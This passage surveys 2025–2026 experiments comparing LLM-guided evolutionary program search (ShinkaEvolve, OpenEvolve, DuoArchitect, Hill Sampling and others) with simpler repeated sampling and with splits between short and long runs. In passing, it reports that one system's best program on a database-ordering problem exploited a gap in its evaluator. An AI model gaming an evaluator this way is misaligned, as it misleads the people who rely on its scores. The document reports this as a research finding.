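Cheng and colleagues found that more information in the request helps a search reach a good solution quickly, while less leaves it freer to find a better one. Their results with different starting programs fit this pattern. For the table-reordering task, OpenEvolve started from the best published algorithm and kept its central idea, grouping rows by long, frequently repeated values. The new version was about three times faster in the run they describe in detail, but hardly better at its main job. For jobs in one cloud region, GEPA started from a simple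 rule instead of the best published policy. Its final policy tracks how long cheap machines usually remain available and saves about 6% more than the published one. The two tasks are too different for this comparison to prove that a simple start is better.

A search can also fail to improve on its starting point. On network congestion, GEPA with GPT-5 scored 68.97 in all three runs, the same as the baseline, while OpenEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro averaged 115.2. A bad starting program can have the same effect, as when Beck and colleagues' searches for sets of integers stayed below 250.

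Cheng and colleagues recommend that the evaluator use varied tests and give feedback that is specific enough to be useful but not so specific that the search tunes programs to individual test cases. In the one-region task, GEPA got feedback from only 30% of the workload records.

### When one test takes a day

In the Berkeley studies, an iteration took between about half a minute and five minutes, but testing a new processor component properly can take more than a day, even in a simulator. Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues introduced DuoDiscover in October 2026 to deal with slow tests. Its agents build quick substitutes for the evaluator while they improve the program. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adapts DuoDiscover to processor design as DuoArchitect.

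They used it to design a *prefetcher*, which predicts what data a program will need next and loads it into the processor's cache in advance. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, had three levels of testing over about 13 days:

| Test | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own quick tests | 1 second to 34 minutes | about 19,800 |
| Shortened standard tests | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
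| Full official tests | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

Thirteen days is enough time to run about 12 full tests one after another, roughly 90 to 150 shortened ones, or over 1,000 tests of 15 minutes. The quick tests therefore allow a much longer chain of improvements, as long as they rank designs correctly. Kon and colleagues checked how often the quick tests put two designs in the same order as the shortened standard tests. A version with 56 sample workloads was 3 times faster than the standard tests and agreed on 86% of pairs. Versions with 16 to 20 workloads were 26 times faster and agreed on 77%. With six or fewer workloads, agreement fell to 50%, the rate expected by chance.

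DuoArchitect uses the quick tests only to decide which designs to submit for the slower ones. The system in *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also evolves programs and quick evaluators together, and it follows a similar rule. A program must go through the real test before it can join the population or replace the current best.

The agents also changed their private copies of the simulator to find out what was worth building. One agent suspected that the processor was losing time because address tables, which record where data is stored in memory, kept dropping out of the cache. It changed its simulator so that the tables always stayed in the middle level of the cache, and programs ran 2.2 to 8.3% faster. Keeping them in the last level gave almost no speedup. The agent therefore built a working mechanism for the middle level, which improved the overall score by 1.24%.

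In the full tests, the final design made programs run 9.2% faster than the standard prefetchers, compared with 3.5% for the winner of a human design competition and 3.9% for an earlier AI-designed prefetcher. With half of the last-level cache removed, programs still ran slightly faster with it than with the standard design and the full cache. On a simulated processor with smaller caches, it gained 14.0% on the 14 four-program combinations used in the search and 12.0% on 469 new ones. Nobody has yet built the design into a chip.

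Kon and colleagues also compared one DuoArchitect run with three separate coding agents that could not share their work. All used Claude Opus 5 and ran for 15 days. DuoArchitect reached an overall speed-up of 6.3%, compared with 4.4%, 3.1% and 2.0% for the separate agents. When the researchers matched computing time on one group of single-core tests, DuoArchitect's lead over the best separate agent was smaller, with speed-ups of 6.4% and 5.8%.

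Kon and colleagues also tested the effect of the starting program. On a processor with half the last-level cache, a search that began with the standard prefetchers reached 9.4%, while one that began with a design already evolved for larger caches reached 8.7%. The best design came from a search on a processor with even less cache, and it beat both others on every cache size tested. Kon and colleagues think that a large cache hides wasteful prefetching, so the search is less likely to remove it. They ran each search only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

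## Experiments comparing evolution with simpler sampling

A record result doesn't show which part of the system produced it. The language model might have written the same program if someone had sent it the same request a thousand times. FunSearch did worse without evolution, but that test used only five runs on one problem and a model from 2023. In 2026 several groups compared evolutionary systems with much simpler methods on equal budgets, and the simpler methods usually did about as well.

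### ShinkaEvolve, a system built to need few candidates

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, is a hard test for a simple method because its developers designed it to waste as few candidates as possible. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that the system reached its circle-packing score with 150 candidates, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands.

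It saves candidates in three main ways. First, it chooses the program to rewrite with a weight that rewards high scores and penalises programs it has already used often:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda (F_i - F_{\text{med}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+N_i}$$

Here $F_i$ is the program's score, $F_{\text{med}}$ is the median score, $\lambda$ is a constant and $N_i$ is the number of programs already derived from it. A program scoring far above the median with nine descendants has a weight of about 0.1, while a median program with none has a weight of 0.5. Second, ShinkaEvolve compares the code of each new program with the stored ones before running it, and rejects near-copies. Third, it uses several language models and gradually favours those whose edits have brought large improvements.

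Lange and colleagues tested each feature on circle packing. *Hill climbing*, which always rewrites the best program, improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the weighted choice of which program to rewrite kept improving. Independent attempts from the starting program did worst. Filtering out near-copies helped a great deal. The evidence for the adaptive choice of models is less clear, since the researchers call its benefit slight in one part of the paper and significant in another.

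### Nine problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal, February 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in a single file of code. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, so poor configuration of ShinkaEvolve probably doesn't explain the results.

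The first method, independent sampling, sends the model the same request every time and keeps the best program. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, asks the model for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and includes them with their scores in the next request. After ten rounds, it starts over without any earlier programs. The random choice doesn't favour high-scoring programs, so the method lacks the selection step that makes a search evolutionary.

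All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. The arrows show whether a higher or lower value is better. AlphaEvolve's results are included for reference, since it probably had a much larger budget and more advice from experts.

| Problem | Independent | Sequential | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (↑) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
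| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (↑) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Heilbronn problem, 11 points (↑) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points (↓) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Sums and differences of sets (↑) | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (↓) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Uncertainty inequality (↓) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
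| First autocorrelation inequality (↓) | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (↑) | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and lost on five, while sequential sampling won on four and lost on three. On the other two problems, every method found the same value. These results support the word "competitive" in the paper's title, but not a claim that simple methods are better. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed several of the results.

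The difference in time was larger. The simple methods took 1 to 3 hours per problem, and ShinkaEvolve took about 10. ShinkaEvolve produced one program per round for 500 to 800 rounds, whereas sequential sampling needed only ten rounds before each restart, and the restarts don't depend on one another. On these problems, most of the extra rounds that ShinkaEvolve had to run in sequence apparently improved the results very little.

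The three researchers found a similar pattern on ten programming contests that call for good approximate solutions. With 50 programs per contest, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. But in 24-hour runs on ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. The data had so many quirks that first drafts almost never ran, and the researchers had to let both simple methods debug their programs. A method that cannot use earlier results is at a real disadvantage when first attempts nearly always fail.

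### Prompts, formulations and noisy scores

Some of a search method's success may come from the instructions in its prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests placing larger circles near the centre and names a suitable numerical optimiser. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. This is weak evidence, because four successes in six runs would split this way a fifth of the time even if the hints made no difference.

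The same hints slightly lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints are meant to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. A different hint, a function that calculates the largest possible radii for given centres, let independent sampling match ShinkaEvolve's best score with 1,000 programs. Comparing systems that each keep their own prompt therefore tests the prompts as well as the systems.

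The way people write down the problem can matter even more. In the uncertainty inequality, the aim is to find a function for which a certain constant is as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and all three methods searched functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\, e^{-\pi x^2}$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are fixed polynomials and the search chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$. They all improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum to $n = 7$ and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. All three methods now reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from searching the old space. In the opposite direction, when they limited the functions for Erdős's minimum overlap problem to ten steps, every method got stuck at 0.3824. In both cases the limit came from the search space.

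Noise can also hide the differences between methods. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS to design agent scaffolds, which here were procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with at most ten calls to a small model. Each search scored its scaffolds on three passes through 30 questions. On the next year's questions, the winning scaffolds dropped more than 10 percentage points, while a simple majority vote among repeated answers dropped about 5 and outscored them all. When the researchers scored the winners ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. The searches had mostly selected scaffolds that had scored well by luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Scoring the most promising scaffolds again before choosing among them produced one that roughly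 matched a majority vote of ten answers.

### Keeping only the best program

Hill Sampling, which Beck and colleagues at Oracle published in September 2026, adds one feature to repeated sampling, namely a memory of the best program so far:

```
ask the model for N edited versions of the best program so far
run and score all N versions
if the top one scores at least as well as the best so far, keep it instead; repeat
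```

It has no archive, no islands and no rule to protect unusual programs. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and eight graphics processors, it reached 2.635983085 on circle packing in about four and a half hours. This beat the best earlier published result without overlapping circles by less than a hundred-millionth. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, it reached 0.380898 in 12 hours with another small model, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. It did no better than repeated sampling on sums and differences of sets, where its starting program limited it.

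Hill Sampling's circle-packing result took 14 rounds of 512 requests, or 7,168 in all. ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 candidates but produced them one after another. Hill Sampling therefore used almost 50 times as many attempts but about a tenth as many rounds, which can be worthwhile for someone with plenty of cheap computing and little time.

Beck and colleagues also compared 64 attempts per round with 512, keeping the total number of attempts the same. The larger rounds reduced the number of rounds from 200 to 25 on circle packing and from 80 to 10 on the overlap problem. The 512-attempt version reached the top score on circle packing and was among the best methods on the overlap problem, so using an eighth as many rounds did not visibly hurt the results.

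The researchers then tried to improve the method on the overlap problem. They let the model edit several of the best programs, added random or deliberately different ones, put several in one request, split the search into 64 small populations, and showed the model the output of its code. None of these changes helped significantly, and most made the results worse. But the researchers chose this problem because it needs the fewest rounds. Mechanisms that preserve variety are supposed to keep long searches from getting stuck, so they had little chance to help in a ten-round search.

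Gideoni and colleagues found that advice mattered for circle packing, but Hill Sampling reached the same top score on that problem with no advice and no starting program. On the overlap problem, Hill Sampling did much worse without a starting program. The effect of expert knowledge may therefore depend on the combination of problem, model and search method, but three runs per setting are too few to separate these factors.

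The other conflict is over hill climbing, which was clearly inferior in ShinkaEvolve's tests but did best in Beck's. The number of attempts may explain this. Hill climbing that tries one edit at a time builds on the first small improvement it finds, while a version that tries 512 at a time can pick the best of them. ShinkaEvolve's careful choice of parent also matters more when a run is limited to 150 candidates.

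Building on earlier programs may also lead to worse results. ShinkaEvolve and every method that Beck and colleagues tried on the sets problem ended at 1.1095, while independent sampling, which generated each program from scratch, reached 1.1237. This is only weak evidence because the experiments used different models.

### Thirty search methods with enough runs to compare them

Most of these comparisons use one to five runs per method, and results can vary a lot between identical runs. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) used more than 3.1 million model calls to study this variation in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They tested 30 search methods on all 12 combinations of four open models and three problems. Their baseline works like Hill Sampling with 4 to 16 attempts per round, and they ran it 30 or 100 times on each combination to measure how much luck affects the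 results.

They added the parts of OpenEvolve to that baseline one at a time, and separately did the same with the parts of TTT-Discover's search. They then asked how often the best of five runs with each method would beat the best of five baseline runs on at least seven of the 12 combinations. A method no better than the baseline would do so at most 39% of the time on average.

The most successful method rewrote the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. It passed the test in 91% of the resampled comparisons, while the full OpenEvolve design passed in 3%, the lowest of all. Even the 91% could easily be luck, because the probability of such a result by chance is 2.3% for a single method but 68% after correcting for the 30 methods tested. The researchers conclude that no fixed method is reliably better than the baseline, but with five runs per method, they could have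 missed a moderate advantage.

Individual features helped in some cases but often made no difference or did harm in others. Tree search, which credits a program with the best result among its descendants, helped on the Heilbronn problem, where the task is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the method during the run. Scores halfway through a run predicted final scores well, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. Their best schedule started 12 searches with different methods and cut them to five, two and finally one. It used as much computation as five full runs and raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%. About 87% of that gain came from the Heilbronn problem, so it isn't clear that the schedule would help much on other kinds of problem.

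### Does it help to work like a scientist?

A system can also structure the model's reasoning. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write the code, run the test and explain any difference from the prediction. When this agent stopped making progress, a second agent proposed a new way to look at the problem, inspired by an unrelated field such as architecture.

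The agent wrote a program that finds short recurring patterns in DNA. The program's patterns rank a real sequence above a shuffled one 84.2% of the time, compared with 80.3% for STREME, a standard tool. To test whether the agent's scientific-method procedure explained this result, Smith removed parts of it in a preregistered experiment with ten versions. Seven of them failed to beat one-shot attempts by the same model with the same instructions. The full procedure scored lower than one-shot sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. A loop that gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt did best.

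Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selection and remixing knowledge already in the model. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from one model, GLM-4.7, on one well-studied problem. The winning version also had access to its previous attempt, so some feedback may still have been useful. The experiment does cast doubt on the value of making a model write out hypotheses and predictions.

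The project's history fits the findings on problem formulation. In the first phase, the agent worked on artificial data, couldn't see which cases had failed, and at one point went 49 runs without an improvement. After Smith switched to real data and restored the detailed results, two of the next 11 experiments brought large gains. Smith had also rewritten the instructions by then, so the gains have no single clear cause.

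### Larger populations and training during the search

Some evidence does favour a larger memory. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve at IBM to look for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. The language models rewrote programs that generate codes of many sizes, rather than proposing codes directly, so a pattern expressed in one edit could be tested at every size.

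Two of the five searches used the same three models but could keep different numbers of programs in memory. The search that could keep 100 programs found nothing that the others lacked. The one that could keep 1,000 found 145 codes that an earlier search had missed, although many of them later proved equivalent to one another. This search also ran for twice as many iterations, so its larger memory may not explain the difference. The last 275 or so of its 500 iterations improved the best score by only 1.2%.

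TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, stores programs and also trains the language model during the search. Beck and colleagues cite its result of 0.380876 on the overlap problem, which is very slightly better than any of their own. Hill Sampling reached 0.380882 when they switched it to gpt-oss-20b, a model one-sixth the size of the one TTT-Discover used.

They also tested a different form of training, which makes random changes to the model's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. A search needs only one exceptional program, and training that makes the model more dependable can make such programs rarer. TTT-Discover trains its model in another way, so the experiment doesn't show whether training helped TTT-Discover.

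### Small budgets and familiar problems

These studies reuse the same few problems, several of which have little room left for improvement. When every method reaches 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality or 12.88923 on the distance ratio, the problem may simply have been too easy to distinguish them. On harder problems, both the simple methods and ShinkaEvolve fell far short. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, while none of the $20 searches got beyond 438. The difference between scores of 402 and 438 is weak evidence about which method would reach 594 first.

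Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for much larger budgets. They point to later work on formal proofs, in which a very simple pipeline competed well with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. That is still a small budget for a company trying to speed up its own research.

The models used in these comparisons are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. A stronger model can do more in a single attempt, which would help independent sampling, but it may also make better use of earlier attempts, which would help evolution. None of the comparisons used a model strong enough to show which effect is larger.

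## Experiments comparing many short runs with fewer long ones

If building on earlier programs often adds little to repeated sampling, a research team might spend its whole budget on many short parallel runs instead of waiting for long ones. Several experiments test this directly by fixing the model and the total budget and varying the number of separate runs that share the budget.

### More attempts or more hours

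In 2024 Brown and colleagues showed that a weak model could outperform stronger ones if it was given many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite problems within 250 attempts, while the best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt. On tasks with no automatic test, the team chose among answers by majority vote or with a model trained to rate them, and both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

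*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on longer tasks than the single repairs in SWE-bench. The tasks were 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. Agents had 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. An agent earned a medal if its result would have won one against the original human entrants, which in a contest with over 1,000 teams means finishing in the top 10%.

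The best scaffold was AIDE, which searches a tree of programs and keeps asking the model to improve its score until time runs out or it has produced 500 versions. Two general-purpose scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. With GPT-4o as the model, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of competitions, about twice the 4.4% of the better general-purpose scaffold, while the other won medals in 0.8%. *AIDE* (2025) reports a nearly fourfold lead over the better scaffold, but that compares AIDE running o1-preview, a stronger model, with the other scaffold running GPT-4o.

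Each attempt was therefore already a deep search, and Chan and colleagues measured what further attempts would add. They ran GPT-4o 36 times on every competition and o1-preview 16 times. If $c$ of $n$ runs won a medal, the chance that a random choice of $k$ runs includes at least one winner is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A competition in which 6 of 36 runs won a medal thus counts as 17% solved with one attempt and 70% solved with six. Across all the competitions, o1-preview's average rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If the competitions had all been equally hard, it would have reached 77% with eight.

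The researchers also gave GPT-4o one long run of 100 hours with room for 5,000 versions, which allows a comparison between width and depth:

| GPT-4o with AIDE | Total running time per competition | Shortest wall-clock time | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 8.7% |
| One run of 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours | 11.8% |
| Six runs of 24 hours | 144 hours | 24 hours | 17.0% |

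The last two rows are not quite a fair comparison, because the six short runs used 44% more computing than the long one. But each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so four 24-hour runs, which take 96 hours of computing, must have reached at least 13.7%, which still beats the 100-hour run.

Part of this lead may disappear in practice, because someone has to pick the best attempt. AIDE wasn't always good at that even within a single run. During the 100-hour runs, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced its best program with a worse one. Chan and colleagues also report that the agents had trouble recovering from their own mistakes, and a fresh start is most useful to an agent that is stuck. GPT-4o did about as well with two graphics processors as with one or none, and the logs the researchers read show no attempt to use the second.

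Both models are long out of date. *Praxist* (2026) describes a recent run on all 75 competitions that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it reports only one final result per competition, so it can't show how much a second attempt would have added.

### A grid of forty runs

Users of evolutionary systems must also choose between many short runs and fewer long ones, and Oved and colleagues studied this choice in more detail than anyone before them. They ran three systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with the same small model, GPT-5 mini. Each system made 40 independent runs of 200 iterations on each of five problems, proposing 8,000 programs per problem.

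They didn't need new runs to test other ways of dividing the budget. To find out what 4 runs of 50 iterations would have achieved, they took sets of four runs from the 40, cut each off at iteration 50, and averaged the best scores. If $M_i(t)$ is the best score in run $i$ up to iteration $t$, the result for $k$ runs is the expected value of

$$\max_{1 \le i \le k} M_i(t)$$

The table gives their results for two of the Berkeley problems: placing AI models on graphics processors and copying data between clouds. Higher scores are better, and the cloud scores are in thousandths.

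| Problem | System | Best split of about 800 proposals | Average full run | Best of 40 full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing models | EvoX | 4 runs × 196 iterations | 26.254 | 26.256 |
| Placing models | OpenEvolve | 36 runs × 22 iterations | 26.240 | 26.256 |
| Placing models | AdaEvolve | 7 runs × 115 iterations | 26.285 | 26.788 |
| Copying data | EvoX | 6 runs × 134 iterations | 1.19 | 1.82 |
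| Copying data | OpenEvolve | 5 runs × 162 iterations | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Copying data | AdaEvolve | 7 runs × 114 iterations | 1.50 | 1.59 |

On the first problem, with a tenth of the full budget, OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs, each stopped after 22 iterations. EvoX, using the same model, did best with 4 runs of nearly 200 iterations each. If an iteration took five minutes and all the runs went in parallel, OpenEvolve would finish in under two hours and EvoX in more than 16.

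The difference in scores is much smaller. A full OpenEvolve run averages 26.240, and none of its 40 runs scored above 26.256, so making 4 long runs instead could have lowered OpenEvolve's score by at most 0.06%. The best balance between the number and length of runs can differ greatly between two systems even when it has little effect on either system's score.

The best system depended on the number of runs. On the data-copying problem, EvoX came last with one run and first with 40. Its results varied widely, so its best run was far above its average, while AdaEvolve's runs were better on average and varied much less. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX led with 40. A team that can do many runs may therefore want a system whose results vary widely, even if a more consistent system would be better for a single run.

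These reversals are less certain than the table suggests. Only 40 runs were available, so each figure in the last column is the score of a single best run, and another 40 runs might produce a different one. Oved and colleagues found that the ranking of the systems stabilized steadily as they added runs, but only late when they made the runs longer.

The results for ordering database transactions are harder to interpret. AdaEvolve seemed to need only 40 iterations, but its top program exploited a gap in the evaluator, so the split reflects how soon AdaEvolve found that gap. For all the problems, the researchers could identify the best split only after they had results for the whole grid, and they know of no way to predict it.

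### Equal token budgets for agents

Evolutionary systems generate one program at a time, but agents that work for hours face the same trade-off in tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied this trade-off in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. They then calculated how often at least one run would succeed if the same total number of tokens were split equally among 1, 2, 5 or 10 runs.

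| Tasks | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
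| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

McFadyen and colleagues call the first two sets *stateless*, because the model only answers a question. They call the other three *stateful*, because the model uses tools in an environment that keeps its changes, such as edited files. Using more runs helped a lot on the stateless tasks but only a little on the stateful ones, where one long run was ahead until the budget was very large. A software agent must read the code, make a change and run the tests before it has a result, and every new run must repeat those steps.

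The large gains on questions should be discounted somewhat. HealthBench gives partial credit, and the researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.38, the median score. About half of all runs therefore succeed by construction, and a model given ten tries will often succeed at least once. The measure is also pass@k, which requires only one success in k tries, but a doctor or patient with ten different answers usually can't tell which one is good. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, but the researchers don't present this as a firm result.

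The single runs also didn't always use all their tokens, because the set-up ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the model got no feedback on whether its answers were correct, this rule ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench. A long run on these tasks therefore usually left part of its token budget unused, while ten fresh starts could use more of it. The two approaches may have used very different numbers of tokens, even though they had the same number available.

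Feedback kept long runs productive for longer. When the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, repeated answers within a run raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 without that information. Few real questions come with such reliable feedback, but formal proofs and code with good tests come close. Longer runs have an advantage in those fields that they lack on open-ended questions.

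### Newer models and longer single runs

The gain from splitting the budget was smaller for newer models on all five sets of tasks. On FrontierMath, three of the more recent models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often get more out of a single long run.

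The trend is suggestive at best because it comes from only six models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. Part of it may simply be that a model that already succeeds most of the time has fewer failures for extra attempts to fix. But that can't explain the cases in which ten runs did worse than one. In those cases, the short runs probably ran out of tokens before they could finish. When the researchers raised the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million tokens to 10 million, success rates rose by 11.7 percentage points on average.

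METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has tracked the length of tasks that models can handle. In November 2024 it published RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that both agents and human experts attempted. RE-Bench became part of METR's wider collection of software and research tasks. By January 2026, that collection had relatively few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026).

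METR therefore added much longer tasks. Its original measurements had shown that the length of tasks the best models could complete was doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the abilities AI research needs, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

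One long run by a strong model may now solve a problem that once took a weak model hundreds of attempts and some luck. Many runs would then be used for harder problems instead, but nobody has published a comparison of short and long runs with the models of late 2026 on tasks that those models still fail.

Some of METR's new tasks have no clear score. For one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reports, so choosing the best one would not have helped. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so a search that relies on the models' scores would pick the wrong candidates.

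### Starting wide and then going deep

A search can be parallel at some stages and sequential at others. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared parallel and sequential search at equal token budgets and then combined them. They used five problems, which were circle packing, two of the Berkeley cloud problems, finding a short route through 100 cities, and writing instructions that help a small model solve school mathematics.

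In the parallel version, the model repeatedly revised the same starting solution and never saw the results. In the 12 sequential versions, it worked from a store of up to 15 earlier solutions. Each sequential version combined one of four ways of asking for a revision with one of three ways of choosing what to revise.

Several sequential versions beat parallel search on every problem, but different ones each time. Most sequential versions did better than parallel search on the route problem but worse on circle packing. The circle-packing budget was only 200,000 tokens, a two-hundredth of what Ishibashi and colleagues gave each system, so the losses there may show only that sequential search needs more time to outperform parallel search.

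To see what went wrong in the sequential runs, Sakarvadia and colleagues measured how varied the solutions were. They used a model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, calculated how similar each pair of lists was, and subtracted the average similarity from 1, so a set of identical solutions scores 0. Parallel search generally produced more varied solutions. In sequential runs, variety shrank over time as the model generating solutions kept receiving its earlier ones and producing more like them.

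Forcing more variety didn't reliably help. The researchers tried rejecting new solutions that were too similar to stored ones. On the problem of running jobs on cheap cloud machines, this raised the average variety from 0.02 to 0.06, while the average cost of the best solution went from $91.94 to between $91.68 and $95.93, depending on the rejection rule. Three established systems, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, produced more varied solutions than the simple versions on most problems but weren't consistently better.

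Successful runs also lost variety, but they had settled on good solutions rather than poor ones. The median score of a run's first 15 solutions predicted how well the run would end up. This fits Ellis and Castro's finding that identical settings led to two separate clusters of results on their shape-packing problem.

Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore used parallel search to choose where the sequential search starts:

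```
revise the starting solution many times, in parallel batches
stop when the best score has stopped improving
keep the 15 best solutions, leaving out near-copies
spend the remaining tokens on sequential search from those 15
```

On the route problem, a search counted as having stopped improving when its best route had shortened by less than 30 units over the last tenth of the budget. With the same total number of tokens, combining parallel and sequential search beat using either alone on all five problems. The established systems improved by 2 to 21% when they started from the single best solution of a parallel stage.

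The result is encouraging because it held for many systems and several models. But the researchers set the stopping rules after looking at the parallel results for the same problems, so the rules may work less well on new problems. The time saved is also limited. If the parallel stage uses half of the tokens, the sequential search still has to use the other half, so the whole run takes at least about half as long as before.

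### Equal computing and unequal time

All of these comparisons equalise calls, tokens or running time. That is the right basis for someone who pays by the token, but it understates the value of parallel runs for someone in a hurry. Ten parallel runs of 1 million tokens finish in roughly a tenth of the time that one run of 10 million takes. On FrontierMath, with a total budget of 5 million tokens, one long run succeeds more often than ten short ones, but the short ones finish much sooner.

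The measurements by Xing and colleagues show how large this trade-off can be. They divided fixed numbers of model calls between rounds and attempts per round, with ten runs for each combination, always revising the best program so far. They scaled the scores so that 1 equals the best published result. The shortfall from 1 roughly followed the formula

$$1 - V \approx K\,T^{\,a + c \ln N}\,N^{\,b}$$

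where $V$ is the average score, $T$ and $N$ are again the rounds and the attempts per round, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents $a$ and $b$ give the separate effects of depth and width, and both are negative, so more of either shrinks the shortfall. If $c$ is clearly negative, each makes the other more effective, and a balanced split does best.

The fitted coefficients for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, give the following scores for 128 calls. The times assume five minutes per attempt and enough machines.

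| Split of 128 calls | Circle packing | Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Shortest wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 128 | 0.912 | 0.864 | 5 minutes |
| 8 rounds of 16 | 0.939 | 0.913 | 40 minutes |
| 128 rounds of 1 | 0.947 | 0.798 | 10 hours 40 minutes |

On circle packing, the deepest search scores best, but it beats eight rounds by just 0.008 and takes 16 times as long. On the distance problem, it is both the slowest and the worst. The formula is an approximation, and it seems to understate what a few rounds can add. In the actual runs with 128 calls, the best split beat a single round by 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on the distance problem. Those gains are probably a little inflated, because the researchers picked the best of several splits after seeing the scores.

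Xing and colleagues suggest that the problems differ in how often the model proposes the right kind of algorithm. If it usually does, a single run will find the algorithm and can use its remaining rounds to improve it. If the right kind is rare, a search with few runs may never find it, and several of their 512-round runs on the distance problem got stuck at poor scores. Starting more runs makes finding the right approach more likely, and further rounds can then improve it.

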